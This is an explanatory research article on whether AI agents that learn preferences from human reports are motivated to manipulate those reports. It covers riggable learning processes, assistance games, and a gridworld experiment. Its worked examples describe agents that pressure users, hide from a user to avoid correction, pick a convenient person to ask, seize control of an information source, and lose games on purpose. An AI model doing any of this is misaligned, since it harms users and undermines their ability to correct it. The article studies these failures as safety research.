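# Whether Bayesian agents that learn preferences from human reports have an incentive to manipulate those reports

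## How an agent learns preferences from reports, and how it could influence them

Preference learning is the branch of AI research in which a machine learns what people want from what they say and do. Designers use it because writing down a complete goal by hand is hard, and a goal with a gap in it can produce absurd behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. A machine that learns its goal from people may avoid this problem, but if it acts while it is still learning, its actions can change what people say, which is its evidence of what they want. It might then do better, by its own measure, by extracting a convenient answer than by finding out the true one. Researchers have argued for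 more than a decade over whether an agent that reasons correctly with probabilities would ever have a reason to do that.

The risk of manipulation depends on the agent learning and acting at the same time. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) points out that engineers usually separate the two, so that the system learns its goal before pursuing it. When both happen at once, human feedback becomes one more thing for the agent to optimise. Combining them is still worthwhile, because a useful assistant should be able to stop halfway through a job and ask what the user wants.

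### The delivery robot

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped to pioneer training from human feedback, described a convenient test case in an essay on the website Arbital. A robot has to carry an item from a shop to its user. It is unsure whether the user would rather have the item at home or at the office, and from past observation it gives home a probability of 0.6 and the office 0.4. In Christiano's version a delivery to the right place is worth 1 and a delivery to the wrong place 0. Unequal values make the example more useful, because one preference is then easier to satisfy than the other:

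| | User wants home (0.6) | User wants office (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot delivers to home | 10 | 0 |
| Robot delivers to office | 0 | 6 |

Before it delivers, the robot can do one of three things without penalty. It can ask the user, who answers truthfully. It can pressure the user, for example by blocking the way and repeating the question until the user gives in. A user under pressure always says "home", whatever the truth. Or the robot can stay out of sight and receive no report.

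Asking is best for the user. A robot that asks always delivers to the right place, which gives the user 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 on average. If the robot hears nothing, its best choice is to go to the home, which gives the user an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 (the office would give 0.4 × 6 = 2.4). A robot that presses the user and then obeys the answer also goes to the home every time, so the user again gets 6, which is 2.4 less than with asking. How much the robot itself expects to gain depends on how the designers have defined its goal.

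### Learning from reports

The general problem has the same parts as the example. The *latent preference* θ is what the person wants, which the agent cannot observe directly. The *prior* P(θ) is the probability the agent gives each possible preference before it acts, 0.6 and 0.4 in the example. The agent takes a first action *a* (ask, press or stay away). The person then gives a *report* *r*, and the agent revises its probabilities and makes a later decision, in this case where to deliver.

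Here, a "report" is any word or action that the agent treats as evidence about θ. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how the evidence researchers used expanded from demonstrations of a task to comparisons between two options, and then to what a person reveals by pushing a robot aside or switching it off. The paper treats all of these as choices, often implicit ones, that people make based on what they want.

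Bayesian updating is the rule for the revision. The agent needs a *likelihood model*, p(r | θ, a), which is its assumption about how probable each report is, given the person's preference and the agent's own action. Bayes' theorem combines this with the prior to give the *posterior*, the probability of each preference after the report:

P(θ | r, a) = p(r | θ, a) × P(θ) ÷ Σ p(r | θ′, a) × P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every possible preference θ′. Suppose that the robot asks its question by telephone, over a bad line on which it hears the right word nine times in ten, and that it hears "office". The posterior for the office is (0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 0.86. A delivery to the office is now worth 0.86 × 6, about 5.1, and a delivery to the home only about 1.4, so the robot heads for the office. Over a perfect line the same word would have raised the probability to 1. That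 is why the action *a* appears in the formula: how much a word should count depends on what the agent did to obtain it.

One source of a likelihood model is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and looks for behaviour that scores well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), inferring the reward function from the behaviour. To do this, IRL assumes that the person acts optimally, or nearly so. A common softer version assumes that people are more likely to take an action the more valuable it is to them, so that small mistakes are frequent and serious ones rare. Even this is a strong assumption about people. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) observe that it fails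 for someone who is still learning the task, and they study what an observer can infer from a person who starts out badly and improves. They prove guarantees for some learning methods and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

The standard IRL observer passively watches a person who acts as if unobserved. In an *assistance game*, the two interact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), define it as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function. The function's parameter θ stays fixed during the game, and only the human observes it. The robot starts from a prior over θ, observes the human's actions, and receives the same reward as the human. If it infers that the human wants coffee, it should fetch coffee for the human, not come to want coffee itself. The shared reward also gives the human a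 reason to teach, so a human who knows the robot is watching may do a task less efficiently to make the goal clearer.

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in toy problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In one episode, the assistant builds the walls too high. When the player breaks a single block, the assistant takes that as a report about the intended height and removes the rest of the extra blocks. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the human and the assistant repeat many times.

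Laidlaw and colleagues also claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the true latent reward and not on the feedback it receives. They add that the method needs a model of how the human will respond, and that an assistant with a poor model may serve real people badly. Much of the later argument is about how far the second claim weakens the first.

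### Influence and manipulation

An agent that can predict people's answers can steer them in many ways besides the robot's crude pestering. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists some. The agent could choose whom to ask, wait until people were tired, use an ambiguous word, or ask a leading question. It could also choose its hypothetical cases selectively. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally much alike, so an agent that generalises from simple examples could collect the ones that suit it. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten the respondent, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

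All of these are *influence*, meaning any effect of the agent's action on which report the person gives. Influence in this sense is very common and mostly harmless. For example, asking a question is influence, because the person would not give an answer without it.

*Manipulation* is harder to define. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often contrast it with rational persuasion, in which honest argument leads people to beliefs they endorse, but disagree about where one ends and the other begins. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes influence as manipulation if it bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found four elements in existing definitions (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and no consensus on which are essential.

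A narrower definition of manipulation is enough for a question about incentives. An agent manipulates a report when it chooses an action because the action moves the report towards a preference that is easier to satisfy, regardless of what the person wants. Manipulation does not require secrecy, and the delivery robot that blocks the user's way hides nothing. An action that happens to produce a false report is not manipulation unless the agent chose it for that effect. An incentive, in this sense, is what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call an instrumental goal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*: an event that the agent can cause and that raises the agent's reward.

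Pressing, as defined so far in the delivery robot example, changes what the user says but not what the user wants. Real influence may change both. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that change the preference itself.

### The robot that avoids its user

In the oldest version of the problem, a robot hides from the user without putting any pressure on them. Christiano's essay begins with a simple algorithm, which finds the reward function that best explains what the user has done so far and then takes the action that maximises it. The delivery robot infers that the user wants the item at home. One of its routes there passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot going the wrong way, they can call out a correction, and the robot will obey.

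The robot's present goal assigns 10 to a home delivery and 0 to an office delivery. If it avoids the restaurant, it will certainly deliver to the home and earn 10. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 0.4 chance that the user will redirect it to the office, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should therefore accept any detour that reduces its reward by less than 4 if the detour lets it avoid being corrected. Pressing the user to say "home" would work equally well, since that answer leaves the robot's plan intact. In this design, pressing therefore has an expected reward of 10, compared with 6 for asking.

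The problem arises because the robot allows a 0.4 chance that it is wrong about the user's preference when it predicts what the user will say, but treats its best guess as certain when it scores the outcome. Making the robot ignore corrections would not solve the problem. Christiano notes that it would then continue to the house over the user's protests, and would still take the detour if the user might switch it off.

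Hedging the goal is not enough either. Suppose the robot weights each delivery's value by the current probability that the user wants it, so a home delivery scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and an office delivery scores 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. It still scores 6 by avoiding the user and delivering to the home. If it asks, it will go to the home with probability 0.6 and to the office with probability 0.4, for an expected score of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 4.56. The robot therefore still avoids the user, because it scores an office delivery at only 2.4 even after the user has said "office", when the delivery would be worth the full 6.

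This second error is called "cake or death", after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. In the blog post *Cake, or death!*, an agent is evenly split over whether it is good to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It could ask its programmer which is good without penalty. But by its current, divided values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it does not ask, and it kills three people. Armstrong's 2015 paper explains that, in general, such an agent resists any change to its values because it judges its future self's actions by the values it holds now.

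### Where the question came from

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, had already proposed a remedy in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it from experience. The forum post *Value learners and wireheading* explains the design with a sandwich drone that must choose between its owner's home and workplace. To choose an action, the agent considers the possible future histories of its actions and observations, and scores each one by the distribution it would hold *at the end of that history*. Christiano recommends this as one of two repairs for the delivery robot. (The other is to let the robot learn what people think of its methods, since any user would object to the detour.) He stresses that future observations must count, because a robot that conditions only on the past still avoids the user. The repaired robot values an office delivery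 at 6 in the histories where the user has said "office". Asking is then worth 8.4 and staying away 6, so the robot goes to find its user.

But if the goal depends on reports still to come, an agent that can choose the reports may be able to choose its goal. *Cake, or death!* contains a second puzzle of this kind. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer, if asked, would say "cake". If it asks now, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split between cake and death, and it can cause three deaths, worth 1.5 in total. So it doesn't ask, even though it knows the answer. Armstrong adds that if cake had been the easier option, the agent would have gone to great lengths to have someone confirm that cake was right.

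In September 2016, Armstrong extended the charge to assistance games in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, a post on an AI alignment forum (Armstrong, 2016). He argued that an assistant able to predict and steer people would force them to confirm whichever preference was easiest to satisfy. Christiano doubted in the comments that anyone would build such an assistant, and Armstrong offered the delivery robot as an example. If the trip to the office uses more energy, and the goal is home delivery if the human says so when asked, he wrote, the robot will make the human say so if it can. Christiano objected that the usual Bayesian design treats the preference as fixed before the agent acts, so nothing the user is made to say can change it. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, likewise understood assistance games to treat the preference as a historical fact. Armstrong replied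 to Christiano that such a design is not easy to achieve, and that most proposals for learning values break its assumptions.

The two sides had different robots in mind, and each was largely right about its own. Both robots prefer asking to staying away, by 8.4 to 6. They differ in how much they value the word "home" after pressuring the user into saying it. That value depends on whether the word sets the goal or only gives evidence about it, and on how well the robot understands the effect of pressure on people. This leaves the question of which designs make pressuring the user better than asking.

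## The case that the incentive is real: agents whose goal is fixed by what people say

Suppose the delivery robot's designers tell it to take the item wherever the user says it should go. The word "home" then sets the robot's goal instead of serving as evidence about what the user wants. Delivering the item to the user's home is right because the user said "home". A robot with these instructions is a *report-defined agent*, and it gains by pressing the user to give a particular answer.

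Asking is still worth 8.4 to the robot, and staying away is worth 6. But if the robot presses, the user is certain to say "home". That makes home delivery the goal, and the robot scores 10.

| Robot's first action | Score the robot expects | What the user gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Press | 10 | 6 |
| Stay away | 6 | 6 |

The robot will accept any loss of reward below 1.6 to press instead of asking. Its reasoning is sound, since it correctly predicts the user's words and maximises a coherent reward function that gives 10 for a home delivery after the word "home" and 6 for an office delivery after the word "office". Armstrong and colleagues show that any agent that learns its reward while acting is equivalent to an ordinary maximiser of a single combined function like this one. The combined function alone does not show whether the agent can manipulate the learning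 process, so they criticise that process rather than the agent's reward or behaviour.

Designers can easily arrive at this design by accident, even though it may look too crude for anyone to choose. Armstrong's post *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of an internet forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. If it can only send the request for the password, it learns a fact about each user. If it can send any message, its best plan is to tell every user the password and then let them in. A reader objected that the measure was at fault, since knowing a password is a poor substitute for having permission. The objection is fair, but the password was an adequate substitute until the bot could talk freely, and its designers could have given it that ability without changing the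 reward rule.

Some legitimate human wishes also have this form. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong imagines an AI system that knows an operation would help a patient but may not operate without consent. The patient's "yes" makes the operation permissible, as well as describing a preference the patient already had. A system that earns reward for operating with consent has a reason to obtain it, so its designers must decide which ways of convincing a patient are acceptable.

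### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

To compare such designs, Armstrong and colleagues use a very broad definition of learning. An agent acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, and the full record of its actions and observations is a *history*, h. A reward function R assigns a score to each complete history. A *reward-learning process* is any rule

P(R | h)

that gives the probability of each candidate reward function once the history is complete. The rule need not resemble learning in the everyday sense. An agent that writes down its own reward function and then obeys it also fits the definition.

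The agent chooses a policy π, a rule for selecting actions. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The policy affects which history occurs, and the history affects which reward function counts. A policy can therefore score well in two ways, by achieving the goal or by changing it.

Ideally, the goal would depend only on the environment, μ, meaning everything about the world that the agent's actions cannot alter, including how people would respond to each thing it might do. A process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule P(R | μ), which links environments to reward functions, satisfies

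P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. The history then serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

The weaker condition concerns averages. Reward functions can be added and weighted like numbers, so every history has an average reward function, e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R. A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the interaction, the expected value of this average,

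Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy. If some choice of policy changes it, the process is *riggable*. The report-defined delivery robot has a riggable process. Asking gives an average goal of 0.6 parts home delivery and 0.4 parts office delivery, and pressing gives home delivery alone.

Unriggability is closely related to conservation of expected evidence, the theorem that a Bayesian's expected posterior, before the evidence arrives, equals the prior. *learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, presents unriggability as requiring a learning process to satisfy this theorem. When the robot asks, its probability for "home" has a 0.6 chance of rising to 1 and a 0.4 chance of falling to 0, so the expected posterior is still 0.6. When it presses, the probability is certain to rise to 1, so the expected posterior is 1, which the theorem rules out for a Bayesian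 update from a prior of 0.6.

The paper illustrates the three properties with a child choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. The child asks either the mother or the father and treats the answer as final. Reward comes more easily to a banker, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. The child applies the same rule in every version of the example, and only the child's beliefs about the parents change.

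Suppose the child is sure that the parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to both say "banker" or both say "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because the parents already share a settled view and asking either one reveals it.

Now suppose the child thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is unriggable, because the average goal is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable, which would require that in every possible family some fact, already in place, determines the right career. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain that banker is right without knowing what the father would say. So banker must be right even in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". But if the child in that family had asked the father instead, the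 child would have become certain that doctor was right, and no single fact can support both conclusions.

In the last version, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable because the child can set its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. It asks the mother, since doing so earns a reward of 10 instead of 1.

Whether a process is riggable depends on how much the agent knows about the people it will ask, as well as on the update rule. A child who at first thinks the parents answer independently, and then overhears them disagreeing, has moved from an unriggable process to a riggable one under the same rule. An agent that gets better at predicting people will tend to move in the same direction, so Armstrong does not expect the problem to fade as agents become more capable.

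### Reversing the goal without changing the average

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show that designers cannot rely on the weaker condition alone, even though they can check it by calculation. Before the game, someone flips a coin. On heads the agent will play white and earn 1 if white wins. On tails it will play black and earn 1 if white does not win. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals without swapping the sides, so that on heads it plays white but earns 1 if white does not win.

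The swap doesn't change the average goal. With or without it, the probability that the agent's goal will be for white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should still make the swap, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one. Against an equal opponent, the swap raises its expected reward from about one half to nearly 1. The agent then loses every game on purpose, although its designers wanted a chess player.

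Armstrong had described the same difficulty in 2015. In a variant of "cake or death", the undecided agent can produce three of one option but only one of the other, and it will find out which is easy before it acts. Without further information, it will produce three of the easy option, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose a reliable source would tell it that the hard option is the moral one. If the agent listens, it will produce one of the hard option, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the probability that cake is moral averages one half whether or not the agent listens, so conservation of expected evidence holds.

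Armstrong's remedy in that paper was to require that the agent's actions leave the expected probability of each goal unchanged *given any fact*, not only overall. This stricter condition forbids listening to the source because, given that cake is easy, listening would move the probability that cake is moral from one half to 0. It also forbids the swap in the chess game because, given that the coin landed heads, the swap changes the goal completely. In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggested a parallel with the statistics of treatment effects. Unriggability seems to require a zero effect on average, and uninfluenceability a zero effect in each individual case. In the chess game, the swap has a large effect in every case, but the effects cancel on average.

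The delivery robot can exploit the same gap. Suppose that it can no longer press the user, but it carries a device that answers in the user's place, saying "home" at random six times in ten. If the robot treats the device's answer as final, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, the same as it expects from asking the user, and the average goal is also the same. If finding the user reduces the robot's total even slightly, the robot will use the device. The user then gets the right delivery only by luck, and averages 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 6 = 4.56, which is less than the 6 the user gets when the robot presses. A process that nobody can rig may therefore serve the user worse than one that the robot rigs.

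Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same expected observations and has the same average reward function after every history, though constructing it may require a larger set of possible environments. Any given policy has the same value under both processes, so the best policy is also the same.

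In the example of the child whose parents answer independently, let B be the banker function and D the doctor function. The replacement process makes the correct function 1.5B − 0.5D in a family where both parents would say "banker", 1.5D − 0.5B where both would say "doctor", and 0.5B + 0.5D where they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of 1.5B − 0.5D and 0.5B + 0.5D is B. The child acts just as before, but is now learning about a fixed fact. That fact is a very odd one, because when the parents agree, the correct function counts success in the other career as a loss.

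This limits how useful the theorem is to a designer. The chess agent's process is unriggable, so it has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and an agent with that counterpart would still throw the game. An uninfluenceable process learns facts, but they may be the wrong ones. A reader of *learning and manipulating learning* gave the simpler example of an agent whose goal is fixed from the start as making its human teacher smile. The agent cannot influence that goal, but it still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The reader concluded that this line of mathematics was probably a dead end. That seems too harsh, because the conditions do rule out one specific failure, in which the agent steers its goal towards whatever is easy, though someone still has to choose a good goal.

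### Losing by every measure

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose that the delivery robot loses 1 point for pressing the user, whatever the user wants. If it presses and then delivers to the home, it scores 9 if home is the goal and −1 if the office is. If it silently delivers to the home, it scores 10 or 0, which is 1 point better in both cases. But the report-defined robot values silence at only 6, because without a report it must allow for the office, and it values pressing at 9. Asking is worth 8.4, so the robot still presses, losing a point to get a report that doesn't change where it delivers.

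Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that the agent follows one policy when another would be sure to score higher on every candidate reward function. In their version, the child knows that the parents disagree and receives a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. Asking her still brings 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father, so the child asks her. The penalty makes this the worse action whether the child will be a banker or a doctor.

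The words "with certainty" matter because a sensible agent can choose a policy that is worse *on average* for every candidate goal, as Armstrong's earlier post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out. Suppose two goals are equally likely to be correct, and an agent can find out which one is and pursue it, gaining 1 on the correct goal and losing 2 on the other. The average score on each goal is then −0.5, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Finding out is still the right choice, because the losses fall only on the incorrect goal. This reasoning can't justify a policy that is sure to do worse on every goal, because that policy also does worse on the correct one.

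The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable reward-learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows its best policy. *Relabelling* a process means replacing each candidate reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, while leaving the rest of the process unchanged. The paper also proves that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

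The core of the proof fits in a small table. If a process is riggable, then at some point in a history two actions, *a* and *b*, lead to two different average reward functions, X and Y. The proof relabels the candidates so that X and Y take these values, and every history that avoids both actions at that point scores 0:

| | Score after *a* | Score after *b* |
|---|---|---|
| X, the goal if the agent takes *a* | 1 | 2 |
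| Y, the goal if the agent takes *b* | −1 | 0 |

*b* scores one point higher than *a* under both functions and, because of the relabelling, under all the other candidates too. But the agent takes *a*, because its goal is then X and it scores 1, whereas if it took *b*, its goal would be Y and it would score 0.

A riggable agent does not always harm itself. The child who faces no penalty for asking the mother sacrifices nothing. But the theorem shows that such an agent is protected by its rewards and not by its learning process, which would fail with different rewards. This protection is uncomfortable to rely on when the designer does not yet know which rewards the agent will learn.

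One reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* proposed a simple fix, in which the agent chooses each action by its current estimate of the reward function and updates the estimate only after seeing the result. Armstrong answered that the estimate depends on the agent's earlier actions. The proposed agent also resembles the robot that hid from its user at lunch, which judged the future by its present goal. A robot that does not foresee that its goal may change will not hide, but Christiano's essay on Arbital notes that such a robot never seeks information and would in some cases loop forever.

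### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on the career example in a four-by-three grid. From the starting square, a pile of money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An episode ends when the agent takes either object, walks into a wall, or has used ten turns. The agent learns its "correct" career from the first parent it visits. Until then it gives the two careers equal weight.

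The researchers used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method in which the agent gradually estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. There were 36 situations, one for each combination of a square and a state of belief (banker, doctor or undecided), and they ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up. They compared the standard agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, regardless of what the agent did. They treated this uninfluenceable process as the correct one, so an agent's true reward is its score by the mother's answer.

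| Beliefs about the parents | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
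| They agree, but the agent does not know on what | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the comparison agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent ends up there too, but takes five turns instead of one, because banker becomes its goal only when it hears her say it, even though it could have predicted her answer. This is a sacrifice with certainty, since going straight north is better under both reward functions.

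The agent does more damage when both parents are certain to say "doctor". If it asks either of them, the doctor function becomes its goal, and it will then earn less than 1 whatever it does. If it asks nobody, it stays evenly split between the two functions and counts the money at half its value, which gives it 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. So it asks nobody, walks one square and takes the money, which is worth nothing by the mother's standard.

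With independent parents the process is unriggable, and the agent does ask, but it asks the father because he is closer. Going to him and back takes three turns, so the agent expects a reward of either 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the true reward is then −0.3. The comparison agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0. The standard agent's true reward matches the comparison agent's only when the parents agree and the agent does not know what they agree on. It then has a reason to ask, and either parent will give the same answer.

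In these very small demonstrations, the researchers stipulated that the mother was right and built in the rule that made a parent's answer final. Q-learning then found the best policy for that rule, as it should in a problem with 36 situations. The results cannot show how often real systems contain such a rule. They do show that, given the rule, an agent can learn by ordinary trial and error to avoid a question or choose a convenient person to ask, without any concept of manipulation or plan to deceive anyone.

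### Processes that people can change as the agent runs

In the paper's conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues make their broadest claim, that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it at run time. The definitions make it easy to see why. Suppose people can correct an agent's goal while it works, and the agent can affect whether they do so or what they say when they do. The agent's policy can then influence its goal, and the average goal would stay the same under every policy only if these effects happened to cancel out, which is unlikely.

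To avoid this, designers would have to define a great deal rigorously in advance. If the process is "ask a parent", they must define what counts as asking and what counts as a parent, in terms the agent cannot stretch. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect symbols to the things they stand for. It is a demanding requirement, since the reason for learning from people in the first place was that nobody could write the whole goal down beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises, processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change. They do not conclude that people should give up the power to correct agents.

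A careful designer can also go wrong. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the riddle of two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. An AI system must find out whether people want cake or death. A cautious designer tells it to investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose the system is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death much easier to provide. It does best to stop investigating at 98%. If it is powerful enough, it can instead take control of the red guard, make sure the guard will say "death", and only then complete its investigation. A cruder instruction, to ask a guard at random and believe the answer, is a proper learning process, although the system may well learn the wrong thing.

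Armstrong's claim is strongest, then, against designs that contain an instruction like "accept what this person says". Such an instruction can hide inside a procedure that looks Bayesian. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, he describes an agent that starts with a 50–50 prior over cake and death and updates according to what the programmer says. Although it has a prior and an update rule, the agent is entirely riggable, because the rule ignores the agent's own influence on what the programmer says.

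Armstrong wrote that post in reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter. Shah had argued that an agent with an optimal policy for an assistance game cannot rig its learning relative to the game's own prior. Shah accepted that a bad prior or update rule could still cause serious harm, but he saw no reason to expect that harm to come through rigging. Armstrong agreed that there will be no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things that are truly beyond the AI's influence, but he added that many processes only appear to meet this condition.

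## The case that a consistent Bayesian agent has no such incentive

Armstrong and Shah agreed that an agent cannot rig its learning when its prior and its updates concern facts it cannot influence. Christiano and Taylor regarded this as the normal case. In the comments under Armstrong's 2016 post on assistance games, Christiano described the usual approach, in which researchers specify how a person's words and actions depend on the person's preference, and the agent uses Bayes' theorem to infer the preference from what it observes. He argued that anyone who writes down such a model will presumably treat the preference as a cause of the words, and as something the agent's actions cannot affect.

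For the delivery robot, this means that the user already wants the item at home or at the office before the robot acts. The user's answer depends on both that preference and how the robot asks, so "home" is evidence whose strength varies with the circumstances. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Learning values versus indifference* made a similar point, arguing that the agent in the post has an incentive to manipulate people only because it treats their word "as truth, rather than as evidence". In the commenter's example, a machine that learns about human morality from button presses will try to press its own buttons if it equates the presses with morality. It will not if it treats morality as one of several possible causes of a press, because a press that it caused itself is no evidence about morality.

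### One model and an unchanging goal

A Bayesian agent of this kind has a single joint model, made up of the prior P(θ) and the likelihood model p(r | θ, a). It uses the model for two jobs. To forecast what the user will say after an action, it adds up the likelihoods over the possible preferences:

P(r | a) = Σ p(r | θ, a) × P(θ)

The robot uses the same forecast to predict what the user will say and to interpret what the user has said, because Bayes' theorem divides by the forecast probability of the user's words. If the robot is certain that a user under pressure will say "home", it must also think that a user who wants the office would say "home" under pressure, so the word is no evidence for either preference.

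The agent also needs a goal, and Christiano's essay on Arbital derives one from Dewey's proposal. The robot gets a static, indirect definition of what is valuable, and only its beliefs about the world change. What the user wants becomes an ordinary empirical question, like whether the shop is open. If *h* is the complete record of the robot's actions and observations, including reports it has not yet received, and u(θ, h) is how well that record serves someone with preference θ, the robot scores the record as

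U(h) = Σ P(θ | h) × u(θ, h)

This looks much like the score of a report-defined agent, since the reports in *h* help to determine which preference counts. The difference appears when the robot averages over the records that a policy π might produce. Because its forecasts and its posteriors come from one joint model, P(h | π) × P(θ | h) equals P(θ) × P(h | θ, π), and the value of the policy becomes

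V(π) = Σ P(θ) × Σ P(h | θ, π) × u(θ, h)

where the first sum runs over preferences and the second over records. For each preference the user might have, the robot asks how well the policy would serve that user, and it weights the answers by the prior. The policy has no effect on the weights. A report can raise the score only by helping the robot to make a better delivery.

Christiano found this approach intuitively attractive and thought it fairly easy to implement in simple settings. He was more cautious about the general case, in which the robot cannot compute the posterior exactly. He also said the approach raises tricky questions about how to combine different possible preferences. The delivery example skips one of these questions by assuming that 10 for a satisfied home-wanting user and 6 for a satisfied office-wanting user are on the same scale.

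### The average belief is the same for every action

The derivation has two steps, and the first is conservation of expected evidence. Take the posterior for some preference θ after each possible report, weight it by the probability of the report, and add up the results. The forecast P(r | a) cancels the denominator in Bayes' theorem, which leaves

Σ P(r | a) × P(θ | r, a) = Σ p(r | θ, a) × P(θ) = P(θ)

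with both sums running over reports. The last equality holds because, for a user with any given preference, the probabilities of all the possible reports add up to 1. The calculation uses P(θ) instead of P(θ | a) throughout, so it requires that θ does not depend on the action.

The table below applies this to four ways of getting an answer. One is the bad telephone line, on which the robot hears the right word nine times in ten. Another is a milder kind of pressure, under which a user who wants the office says "home" half the time and a user who wants home always says "home".

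| Robot's first action | Chance of hearing "home" | Probability of home after "home" | Probability of home after "office" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in person | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ask over the bad line | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Press mildly | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Press hard | 1 | 0.6 | (never happens) | 0.6 |

Pressing makes the word "home" more likely but weakens it as evidence by exactly the same amount, so the agent's expected belief stays the same. Christiano called this kind of quantity a *martingale*, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. He wrote that an agent with a causal model has this property as long as its actions do not affect the person's values, for example because those values are fixed before its first action. *Value learners and wireheading* attributes to Dewey the same observation, that the agent cannot deliberately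 make one utility function more probable if the probability distribution over utility functions is well behaved.

### Why a constant average is not enough

All four actions in the table lead to the same average belief, but they do not serve the user equally well. Conservation of expected evidence therefore can't explain why the robot should ask in person. Armstrong made a related objection in his exchange with Christiano, citing Taylor's example of an AI that forces a person to answer a question at random. The AI's average belief doesn't change, but the answer is worthless. The same is true of the previous section's device, which answers "home" six times in ten.

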